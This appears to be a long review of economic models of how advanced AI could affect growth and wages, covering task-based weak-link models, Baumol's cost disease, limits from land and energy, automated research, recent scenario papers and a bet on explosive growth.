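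Trammell and Korinek's rule, which ignores depreciation, compares the rate at which capital can grow, sA, with the rate at which technology makes workers more productive, g. The economy grows at the lower of the two rates if the elasticity is below one, and at the higher if it is above one. If sA is 40% and g is 2%, an increase in the elasticity from below one to above one raises growth from 2% to 40%. If sA is only 1%, the same change raises growth from 1% to 2%.

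Most estimates put the present elasticity at or below one. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a change, such as rising growth and a fast-growing share of computers in total capital, and did not find them. Trammell and Korinek report that extending his tests to 2025 leads to the same conclusion. This is good evidence that the change had not happened by then, but poor evidence about machines that don't exist yet, because the elasticity was estimated from existing equipment such as ovens and lorries.

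Fast growth could also occur with a steady labour share in one special case. In this case, machines can build more machines without human labour, but consumer goods still require both capital and labour. The two are combined in a Cobb-Douglas production function, with capital earning a third of the income from consumer goods. If the machines multiply at 40% a year, consumption grows at a third of that rate, about 13%, and workers keep the other two-thirds of the income. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods to be exactly one.

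Even an economy in which tasks remain complements could grow quickly for a time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks and lets AI automate only cognitive work. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. US growth reaches 15% a year and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. The paper assigns no probability to this scenario. In its modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI.

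### Hanson's model

The modern version of this argument goes back to the economist Robin Hanson. In September 1998 he announced a first draft to a mailing list in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, concluding that growth "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more". The finished paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds computers to the Solow model. Some computers are ordinary tools that help workers. Others can do a worker's job but are at first too expensive for anyone to buy.

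Hanson gave labour a share of 25%, ordinary capital 50% and computers 2%. These add up to less than one, so that doubling all the inputs would raise output by only 71%. He chose this on purpose, to keep growth from accelerating without limit. General technology improves 1% a year, the population grows 1.5% and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. Growth before and after the switch is then:

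before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.02) = 4.3%

after: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.27) = 45%

In this model, the economy doubles every 16 years before the switch to machine labour and every 18 months after it. Labour's 25% share moves from people, whose numbers grow slowly, to machines, whose price is falling rapidly. The denominator of the growth equation also shrinks, because more of the inputs can now grow along with output.

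Hanson's growth estimate depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If they halved every four years instead of every two, growth after the switch would be about 25%. When Hanson reserved a 5% share of output for jobs that only humans could do, the economy still doubled every 27 months, compared with every 18 months otherwise. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, growth began to accelerate without limit once machines had taken over just 4% of labour's share.

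The paper also cites Hanson's own projection from the history of world growth, which put the median date for the world economy to start doubling every year or two at around 2025. That date has passed, and the economy still takes about two decades to double. This counts against the projection, but the model doesn't include a date by which computers become cheap enough to replace labour.

### Expensive robots and rising wages

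Trammell and Korinek show that, given enough time, firms would replace workers with robots even if robots were expensive. In their model, a firm can invest in equipment for its workers or in robots that replace them. As equipment accumulates, wages rise, and the return on more equipment would fall if technology did not keep improving. At some point, buying a robot to save a wage brings a better return than buying more equipment.

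When capital earns a third of income, firms start building robots once capital per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot. World output is about $33,000 per worker, so if capital is worth three years of output, each worker has about $100,000 of it. Firms would then want robots that cost less than $200,000. The average wage in this example is $22,000, so a $200,000 robot that replaces one worker earns 11% a year, the same as ordinary equipment. A $1 million robot would earn 2.2%, so no firm would buy it.

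However, if technology keeps raising capital per worker by 2% a year, capital per worker reaches $500,000 in about 80 years. By then wages have risen enough to make even the $1 million robot worth buying, although its price hasn't fallen. From that point on, extra capital can replace workers, and the economy moves to the fast path.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that fast growth and a falling labour share will probably arrive eventually if machines that can do all work can be built at any cost. This seems right, but it depends on the price of a robot staying fixed while wages rise fivefold. If building robots took a lot of skilled labour, and the builders didn't become more productive, robot prices would rise along with wages, and so would the wage at which robots become cheaper than workers.

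### Cunningham's 100 million AIs

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay from 2026, the economist Tom Cunningham ignores the machines' cost and asks what would happen if they simply appeared. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can, including physical tasks through a robot. He starts with 100 million human-equivalent AIs, roughly the number of top-end AI chips he expects to exist in 2030 (measured in units of Nvidia's H100), and doubles them every year. In his scenario, the AIs are all in the United States and make up most of the workforce, so total labour also roughly doubles each year.

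With a Cobb-Douglas production function and a labour share of two-thirds, each doubling of labour raises output by 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)), even if capital doesn't grow. Cunningham's draft understates this effect, putting it at a third of GDP.

The first 100 million AIs, spread across the whole world, would add 3% to a workforce of 3.6 billion and less than 2% to output. If their number doubled every year, it would reach 10 billion in 6.6 years. Total labour would then be 3.8 times what it was, and world output would be 2.4 times as large with no extra capital, a gain of about $170 trillion. If capital grew in step with labour, the gain would be $333 trillion. In either case, 10 billion AIs would out-produce today's world on the measure that compares GDP with and without the system.

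Cunningham expects GDP to be doubling every year before long, once capital responds to the extra labour and output. That growth rate is right, but the economy would be very short of buildings and equipment. If it saves 25% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, an economy that doubles every year can hold capital worth only about a third of a year's output, compared with around three years' worth now. Each worker, human or artificial, would produce about a third as much as it would with today's ratio of capital to output.

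The exercise also assumes that the number of AIs can double every year, and this is its weakest part. If a machine that did one person's work cost $10,000, going from 5 billion to 10 billion of them in a year would cost $50 trillion, or nearly everything that an economy of that size would save. The exercise extrapolates the yearly doubling from chip sales during a period when chips took a tiny share of world saving.

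Cunningham answers several objections, including that businesses can take decades to adopt a new technology. To allow for this, he supposes that each year the economy closes just 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output. Potential output is 32 times as large after five years, so the gap widens and actual output grows faster each year. It is 3.5% higher after one year, 38% higher after three and nearly three times as large after five. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument has the same flaw as before. Potential output grows because people keep buying chips, and they would have to pay for the chips out of an economy that has hardly grown in the first few years.

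Some critics point out that certain tasks would still hold production back. He answers that AI which leaves such tasks to people isn't yet AGI as he defines it. That is fair, but the whole disagreement then becomes about when, if ever, such AI will exist. Others doubt that more intelligence would be worth much, and he answers that his exercise adds only more workers of ordinary ability.

Economists as a group expect far less. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Cunningham discusses, experts expected rapid AI progress by 2030 to add about 1.5 percentage points to growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. Even the experts' pessimistic forecasts seem to be higher with rapid progress than without it, so they apparently expect AI to raise growth, but only modestly. This counts against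 the explanation, offered by some, that the forecasts are moderate because AGI could shrink GDP as well as raise it. Cunningham notes that this possibility should make the range of forecasts much wider.

### Land, energy and minerals

Machines need somewhere to stand, power to run on and metal to build them from. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input to the production function and call it land for short:

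Y = A × F(K, L)^a × W^(1 − a)

Here W is the amount of land, a is the combined share of capital and labour, and A now stands for technology in general. Over the long run, capital grows at the same rate as output. If machines can stand in for labour, F grows at that rate too, so growth has to satisfy g = g_A + a × g, where g_A is the growth of technology. Rearranging gives

g = g_A / (1 − a)

Before automation, capital is the only input that can grow with output, and it earns about 33% of income. If the population is fixed and technology improves 1% a year, the economy grows by 1%/0.67, or 1.5%, a year. After automation, every input except land can grow. If land earns 5% of income, the economy grows by 1%/0.05, or 20%, a year, more than thirteen times as fast. Growth would be 10% if land earned 10% of income, and 5% if it earned 20%.

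Land prevents growth from accelerating without limit when technology improves at a constant rate. It would also eventually stop growth if technology stood still, though that could take a long time. In the earlier example, where output grew a hundredfold in 11.5 years, adding a 5% land share and changing nothing else lengthens this to about 14 years.

The formula favours the optimists' case because a Cobb-Douglas function allows machines to replace land indefinitely. If land and machines are instead complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and an initial land share of 5%, a hundredfold rise in everything else raises output only 17-fold, and landowners end up with 84% of all income. No amount of machinery could raise output more than 20-fold.

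Trammell and Korinek give three reasons to think such a limit is still distant. Natural resources earn less than 5% of world income, and the share isn't noticeably rising. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics are found at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so anyone with enough energy can mine and refine more of them.

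The low income share is the least convincing of these. It shows only that resources are not scarce at today's level of demand. Trammell and Korinek themselves suggest that the share has stayed low only because people kept finding ways to get more out of each resource. If output doubled every couple of years, new methods and new supplies would have to arrive much faster than they have in the past. Short-run estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often far below one, which means that other inputs are poor substitutes for energy over short periods.

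The figure for sunlight is more persuasive, but fast growth would reach it quickly. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) simulates the world's energy supply with demand growing 15% a year because of AI, against 2% without it. A 5,000-fold increase takes 426 years at 2% and 57 years at 15%. It would take 21 years if energy use grew 40% a year along with output. In the simulation, coal, oil, gas and uranium run down while solar and fusion power expand, and collecting sunlight in space is the next step. The 15% is an assumption, so the simulation can't show that AI would make energy demand grow that fast.

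Solar panels couldn't cover the whole planet, but panels over 1% of its surface that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would supply about ten times the energy people use now. That would be enough for an AI system the size of today's economy, which needs enough energy to double world output. It would not be enough for a hundredfold expansion unless machines became much more efficient or other energy sources grew as well. Even in the example with an elasticity of 0.5, the economy could double its output on the same land with 2.1 times as much of everything else.

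Over the next decade, the more serious difficulty is building power stations and grids quickly enough. Sytsma cites an estimate that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level. In the simple models, such a shortage amounts to a lower A, because a machine without a power connection produces nothing.

Trammell and Korinek accept that resources may become the bottleneck in the very long run, even if machines do all the production and research. They still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before then.

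### RAND's simulation

Most of these models use a single set of assumptions. Sytsma instead ran 1,000 simulations of economic growth from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from wide ranges. The simulations compare an economy where AI only assists people with one where autonomous AI agents are perfect substitutes for human workers. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought.

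| | Assistive AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 2.0% | 4.6% |

By 2045, GDP with autonomous agents is on average 3.55 times as large as GDP with assistive AI. Growth is explosive in a minority of runs, which pull this average up, and in some of them the ratio reaches several powers of ten. At the median growth rates, the economy with agents ends up only about 65% larger. In 2% of the runs it ends up slightly smaller, because the agents are inefficient and hardware is scarce.

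Perfect substitution alone therefore doesn't guarantee growth of anything like 40% a year. In Sytsma's model, the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on computing hardware. A large AI sector that reinvested half its output would spend far more. The most important number is how many agents a given amount of computing can run. Because there is no direct evidence on this, Sytsma let it vary a thousandfold, and in many of the draws the agents are too expensive to multiply quickly.

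The model leaves out energy limits, accidents and the disruption from job losses, so its estimates are probably too high in those respects. Even so, its median results come close to the thought experiment. If the world economy followed the two median paths from 2025, output in 2045 would be higher with autonomous AI than with assistive AI by an amount equal to 97% of 2025 GDP. That gain would come from all the world's AI agents together, whereas the thought experiment gives a single firm control of them.

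## Tasks that stay hard to automate, in production and in research

Growth in these models is fastest when machines can do all the work people do, and it may be much slower when they can do only most of it. A hospital that gets free, perfect software for diagnosis still needs nurses, beds and surgeons, and can't treat many more patients without more of them. Economists' disagreements about AI and growth are mostly about how much of the economy is limited in this way, and for how long.

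### Output as a combination of tasks

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira described production as a set of tasks that either workers or machines can perform. Automation hands a task over to machines. If the tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, output is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1 − a)

If technology grows at a rate g and people save a steady fraction of output, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − a), where a is the share of tasks that machines perform and also capital's share of income. If g is 1%, output per worker grows 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 3% when they do two-thirds and 10% when they do nine-tenths.

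Machines have taken over a huge number of tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so growth and the capital share should both have climbed. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One possible reason is that people invent new tasks for workers about as fast as machines take over the old ones. The explanation that Aghion and colleagues develop is that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. Output is then

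Y = [w₁x₁^((e − 1)/e) + w₂x₂^((e − 1)/e) + …]^(e/(e − 1))

Y is output relative to today's, x₁ is the amount of the first task relative to today's, w₁ is that task's share of today's spending, and e is the elasticity between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1/(w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + …)

Suppose one task accounts for 5% of spending. If the economy gets an unlimited amount of it, its term drops to zero and output rises to 1/0.95, a gain of 5%. If the economy loses nine-tenths of it, its term rises to 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, and output falls to 1/1.45, a loss of 31%. Economists call this a weak-link model because a severe shortage of one task lowers output much more than an abundance of it raises output.

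### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol noticed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while those with slow productivity growth, including many services, tend to expand. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it follows from the formula. Suppose half of all tasks become ten times cheaper to perform and the rest don't change. At an elasticity of 0.5, the cheaper half's share of spending falls from 50% to 24%, and output rises 2.3-fold. If those tasks become a hundred times cheaper instead, their share falls to 9% and output rises 3.3-fold. Output can't rise more than fourfold, however cheap those tasks get.

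Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Their best example is computing. Colossus, a British code-breaking machine of 1943, did 500,000 operations a second, and the fastest computer of 2016 did nearly 200 billion times as many, but economic growth did not speed up. Power stations, which are just as essential, became only modestly more efficient over the same period, and thermodynamics limits how efficient those that run on heat can become.

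In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. They eventually do almost all tasks, yet growth settles at 2% a year and workers still receive about two-thirds of income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. At an elasticity of 0.5, growth of 2% requires machines to take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, they would be doing 63% of all tasks after 100 years and 95% after 300.

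This explains well how two centuries of automation could leave growth steady, but it doesn't imply that growth must stay at 2%. Even with weak links, growth depends heavily on the pace of automation. If machines took over 5% of the remaining tasks each year, the same model would give growth of 10%. Beyond some pace, capital can't multiply fast enough to keep up with automation, and the economy behaves as if machines could do everything. If people save 25% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year and a machine produces output worth its own price in a year, the economy reaches that point when machines take over about 10% of the remaining tasks a year, with growth of 20%.

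### If a share of all tasks became free

An extreme case shows how much weak links hold back output. Suppose an AI system performs a share s of all tasks for nothing, in unlimited amounts, and everyone who used to do those tasks moves to the others. Output rises by the factor

1/(1 − s)^(1/(1 − e))

When half of all tasks become free and the elasticity is 0.5, output quadruples. It doubles because the free half no longer limits it, and doubles again because twice as many people can work on the other half.

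| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output rises, elasticity 0.5 | Output rises, elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 29% | 2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 41% | 2.9-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 90% | 100-fold | 22-fold |
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 464-fold |

If the elasticity is 0.5, a system that made 29% of the world's tasks free would add as much output as the world produces now. At an elasticity of 0.25, it would have to make 41% of them free. Both figures are well short of full automation, so the thought experiment seems less far-fetched than it first sounds.

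The assumptions are generous, though. AI work costs something, and the gain is much smaller if tasks become only ten times cheaper. People who change jobs would also have to be as good at their new work as those already doing it. If half of all tasks became free and nobody changed jobs, output would double instead of quadrupling. The remaining tasks would also need twice the buildings and equipment, since extra surgeons are little use without extra operating theatres.

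The elasticity is also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a value that traces back to one study of three broad groups of occupations, and they report that other estimates range from below one to above one. All of these estimates come from economies in which people do most of the work, so nobody has observed how easily tasks replace one another when machines do 90% of them.

The example also implies that the system's owner earns nothing, because the tasks the system performs are free. The whole gain goes to the people who perform the remaining tasks and the owners of the equipment used in them.

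### Automating research

Technology improves because people look for better ways of doing things, and AI could do some of the looking. Growth theorists describe this with an idea production function, which in its simplest form is

growth rate of A = c × R/A^b

Here R is research effort, c is a constant and b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Korinek and colleagues use b = 3.1 for the American economy, taken from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others. At that value, each time technology doubles, it takes 8.6 times as many researchers to maintain the same growth rate. In the long run, technology grows 1/3.1 times as fast as research effort.

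If AI researchers could fully replace human ones, and their number doubled every year, that formula would give technology growth of about 22% a year. In a similar calculation by Cunningham, raising the growth of research labour from 5% to 100% a year raises productivity growth twentyfold.

However, doubling the number of researchers may not double the amount of useful research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two teams can produce the same result, and the duplicate is worth almost nothing. If each doubling of the number of researchers increased useful research by only 41%, the 22% would fall to 11%.

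Research has weak links too. Aghion and colleagues treat it as a set of tasks, just as they treat production. If half of all research tasks became free, effective research would quadruple at an elasticity of 0.5. Technology would eventually be 56% better than otherwise, but its growth rate would gradually return to its original level. Growth would stay higher only if AI kept taking over more research tasks. If it took over 5% of the remaining ones each year, technology growth would be about 3 percentage points higher, provided that the number of machines doing the research grew fast enough.

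### When growth becomes explosive

In this literature, "explosive" growth can mean either that growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, or that output becomes infinite at a particular date, which economists call a singularity.

An explosion in this mathematical sense can take a long time. Suppose that technology improves itself and that its growth rate is proportional to the square root of its level. The singularity then arrives after 100 years if growth starts at 2% a year, and after ten years if it starts at 20%.

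Aghion and colleagues also show that growth can explode even if people still do some of the work. Their result applies when tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, in both production and research. Let r be the share of research tasks that machines perform and a the share of production tasks. If output rises in proportion to technology, growth explodes when

r/((1 − a) × b) > 1

The reasoning is that better technology raises output, part of the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. Trammell found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct one. With b at 3.1 and machines doing a third of production, even fully automated research gives only 0.48, so growth doesn't explode. For growth to explode, machines would also have to do 68% of production. If they did the same share of tasks in research and production, they would need to do 76% of both.

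These thresholds lend fair support to predictions of explosive growth, but they assume an elasticity of one. If the elasticity is below one and automation remains incomplete, the tasks left to people eventually limit growth.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to several research sectors. Progress in one sector speeds up progress in others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough.

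The result depends heavily on that last condition. Six years is also very little time for better software to lead to better factories. The result is strong evidence that automating a single sector could matter far more than the sector's size suggests, but it is only weak evidence about when that would happen.

Some limits would remain even if AI did all the research. People may find it harder to make discoveries partly because they have to learn more before they reach the frontier, and an AI system that can absorb the whole literature wouldn't have that problem. But if the easy discoveries are used up, AI faces the same shortage. Aghion and colleagues compare AI to a fisherman who may be more skilled but can't change what is in the pond.

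They also consider an AI that becomes unboundedly good at thinking. Output would become unbounded too only if physical tasks were inessential or if the AI could keep finding ways to improve them. Natural laws might prevent endless improvement in some essential processes. If every invention becomes obsolete almost at once, firms also earn nothing from paying people to do the human part of research, and progress could slow because no one is willing to fund it.

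### AI that improves AI

A feedback loop seems easiest to start in the software that runs AI. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by the research organization Forethought, gives rough odds, based on judgement, that a single loop could keep progress accelerating on its own. They are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips, though that last loop requires new factories.

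*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback in the software loop with the speed at which further progress becomes harder. When the ratio of the first to the second is below one, the effects of an improvement weaken from one generation of AI to the next. For example, if each improvement led to another 80% as large, they would add up to only five times the first. When the ratio is above one, the effects grow until research gets too difficult. The time needed to develop each generation also limits the pace.

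In the same model, an industry can be self-amplifying even if no single organization is, because laboratories learn from one another. The thought experiment's single owner might therefore reach an economy-sized system fastest by sharing improvements with rivals, who would then have systems of their own.

Efficiency gains alone may not automate all of AI research, because some tasks may be too hard for an AI system no matter how many copies of it are run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. A model that ignores this difference implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could out-research Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

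Researchers also need compute to run experiments and data to train new models on, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes. If a trial run takes a month on 10,000 chips, a million extra AI researchers can help choose a better trial, but they can't all run their own.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The model by Korinek and colleagues, published by Anthropic's institute in September 2026, applies the task framework to the United States up to the start of 2030. In the model, AI can be used in cognitive jobs that make up 62% of employment. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

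| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI performs or assists with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Stock of ideas, compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.2% | +0.6% |

The extreme scenario requires AI's share of workers' tasks to rise more than twentyfold in three and a half years, from the model's estimate of about 1.4% in mid-2026.

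In that scenario, AI affects 30% of workers' tasks and raises GDP by 32%. The gain isn't larger partly because workers' tasks account for only 60% of spending, so AI affects 18% of the total, and partly because AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 55% rather than making them free. By the weak-link formula, that raises productivity by 13%, whereas making those tasks free would raise it by 49%. The higher return on investment then draws in 56% more capital, which brings the GDP gain to 32%. If the whole world followed this path, AI would add about a third to world output, much less than in the thought experiment.

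In the model, the extra research that AI makes possible adds little to the stock of ideas within a few years. Research's share of GDP rises slowly, from 3.5% in 2024 to 4.1% in 2030, and AI doesn't change that share. An economy that is 32% larger therefore does about 32% more research, which raises the growth of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year. If the extra research continued, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger.

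But these figures are of limited use for judging the effects of AI that improves itself, because in the model new ideas don't make AI any better or help it take over more tasks. Any gains from self-improvement are already in the assumed productivity figures, and Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. Korinek is also one of the economists behind the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years. The two papers get such different results mainly because only the simulation includes the feedback from new ideas to AI.

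### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who worked on both the Aghion paper and the Anthropic Institute's model, has also tried to measure how weak links affected past growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. At that rate, a machine that starts out level with a worker is more than four times as productive after 50 years. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because productivity at that task then grows at the machines' faster rate. In a summary of a Princeton webinar, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), they attribute about half of past growth to automation.

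If the past is a guide, automation brings large gains, but slowly. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by 2%, or by 4% once the people who used to write it had moved to other work. This suggests that superhuman programming would not transform the economy by itself. But this estimate is a poor guide to AI in general, because AI could do far more than the work firms now count as software.

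Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while making its dangers arrive sooner, since someone who misuses AI to break the financial system needs to damage only one link.

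The forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti forecast in an earlier version of their paper that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, in which everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports this figure but argues that growth will be at least 30% a year by then, because its author expects automation to come sooner.

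Weak links alone don't determine whether growth in 2040 will be 2% or 13%. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti say their one key assumption about the past is that the tasks automated next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. That is plausible for firms choosing which machines to buy. AI laboratories may find it harder to choose the order in which tasks are automated, since language models learned to write essays long before robots could reliably fold laundry.

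### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas predict economic growth of perhaps 4% to 5% a year in rich countries over the next 10 to 15 years. They consider rates above 10% extremely unlikely, even though they think AI's abilities are already growing explosively and will continue to do so. They are replying to people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to between 10% and 15%.

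They suggest starting with the size of the economy that a growth rate implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year, which would already be remarkable. One that grows 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Working out these sizes is a good way to check whether someone believes their own forecast, but it isn't an argument against high growth, since people in 1800 would also have found today's incomes hard to picture.

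Standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, Moll and Imas agree, but they think it would take five things at once:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a great deal of value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

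The assumption about spending is Baumol's argument again. Moll and Imas list several things that could make it false, including messy jobs that AI can only partly do, services that people want another person to provide, and scarce physical inputs.

Cyberattacks are a worry in an economy of weak links. In the formula, an attack that wiped out nine-tenths of a task worth 5% of spending would reduce output by 31%, several times the gain from having unlimited amounts of that task. But such a loss could rule out fast growth only if it were lasting or frequent.

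The claim that all five must hold is too strong. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% although research hardly speeds up, so explosive technological progress isn't necessary, at least for a few years. The assumptions also aren't independent. If they were, and each had a 72% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 20%. But AI that could automate most of the economy could probably automate much of its own research too, which would raise the joint probability.

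Moll has bet money on his view, though Imas is not part of the bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Three other people have bet on the same terms, bringing the totals to $60,000 and $240,000.

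At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if fast growth has a 20% chance. Moll therefore only has to believe the chance is below 20%, which is a weaker claim than "extremely unlikely". MacAskill has to believe it is higher, probably by some margin, because winnings would matter less to most people in an economy growing that fast. If the United States followed the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, MacAskill would narrowly win in early 2030.

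### Does a bottleneck mean that AI is unfinished?

Cunningham responded to the weak-link argument in April 2026, some months before Moll and Imas wrote. He argued that if AI leaves some tasks to people, it isn't yet AGI. He thinks economists who predict modest growth, including Jones and Tonetti, are really predicting that AGI won't arrive for decades, and he wants to know why they are so confident.

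He is right about tasks that AI can't do yet. The table of free tasks also supports him, since the last few percent of automation matter more than everything before them. At an elasticity of 0.5, going from 90% to 99% of tasks automated raises output another hundredfold.

Some bottlenecks would remain even if AI could do everything. Drug trials would still take time, because side effects can be slow to appear. Thermodynamics would still limit power stations. And some customers want a human teacher or therapist even if a machine is just as good, so a machine can't provide the service they want.

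Cunningham replies to the last point that such preferences affect workers' share of total income, while the output of everything else keeps doubling. He also notes that people have spent 200 years replacing local tailors and musicians with factories and recordings. Both points are fair, but if people spend most of their money on human services, real GDP can grow slowly even while everything else becomes abundant. The limit on output is also high. If the services that people insist on getting from other people account for 10% of today's spending, and AI makes the rest free, output can rise a hundredfold at an elasticity of 0.5.

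### What experts forecast

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected rapid AI progress to add only about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, even though the scenario they were judging assumed large advances. Cunningham reports that, in this scenario, by 2030 robots can find their way around any home and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days.

An extra 1.5 percentage points of annual growth makes the economy about 45% larger after 25 years. The free-task formula gives the same gain if 17% of tasks become free at an elasticity of 0.5. Even if tasks could not replace one another at all, freeing 31% of them would be enough, because the people who used to do them could move to other work. The experts were imagining AI that is better than people at more than half of all tasks, with another 20 years to spread.

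Their forecast is hard to reconcile with cheap AI that firms are free to use, but it could still be right if AI stays expensive, firms adopt it very slowly, or laws and customers keep people in most jobs.

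## Wages, and who would buy the output

Workers' share of income can fall almost to zero while their wages rise. The average wage, which is the labour share times output divided by the number of workers, is now about $17,700 a year. If machines raised output a hundredfold and the labour share fell to 1%, the world's 3.6 billion workers would split $120 trillion, or $33,000 each. At a labour share of about 0.5%, the average wage would be the same as it is now.

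### Four cases for wages

Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall. In their simplest case, capital and labour are the only inputs, and doubling both doubles output. Suppose again that labour initially receives half of income and effective capital grows a hundredfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour share afterwards | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | rise 3.9-fold |
| 1 | 50% | rise 10-fold |
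| 2 | 9% | rise 5.5-fold |
| Perfect substitutes | 1% | don't change |

If the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 2, workers' share of income falls by four-fifths, but they still earn more than five times as much as before. Because machines are imperfect substitutes for workers, each worker's labor becomes more valuable as machines multiply. If machines are perfect substitutes, adding more of them doesn't raise wages, which grow only if workers themselves become more productive.

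Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the immigrants have the same mix of skills as the natives, wages return to their original level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, natives gain as a group, though those whose skills most resemble the immigrants' may lose.

Wages can fall if robots draw capital away from workers. Suppose ordinary equipment brings in 11% of its cost each year, and then robots appear that bring in 100% and need no staff. Bakery owners stop replacing worn-out ovens and buy robots, until ovens are so scarce that they bring in 100% too. If equipment earns a third of the income in firms with human staff, each worker ends up with 1/27 as much equipment and a third of the old wage. With the same one-third share, robots that improve 10% a year push wages down unless the technology that workers use improves by more than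 5% a year, compared with about 2% in the past.

This case assumes robots and people make the same goods. If bakers made something robots couldn't, its price would rise as ovens became scarce, and that would support the bakers' wages.

Scarce land lowers wages further, because people and machines compete for it. If land earns 5% of income in a Cobb-Douglas production function and machines are perfect substitutes for people, a hundredfold rise in machines and workers combined lowers wages by 21%. If land is harder to replace, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same rise lowers wages by 97%, from $17,700 to about $500 a year. Wages might not buy enough food, even though comparative advantage would still give everyone something useful to do.

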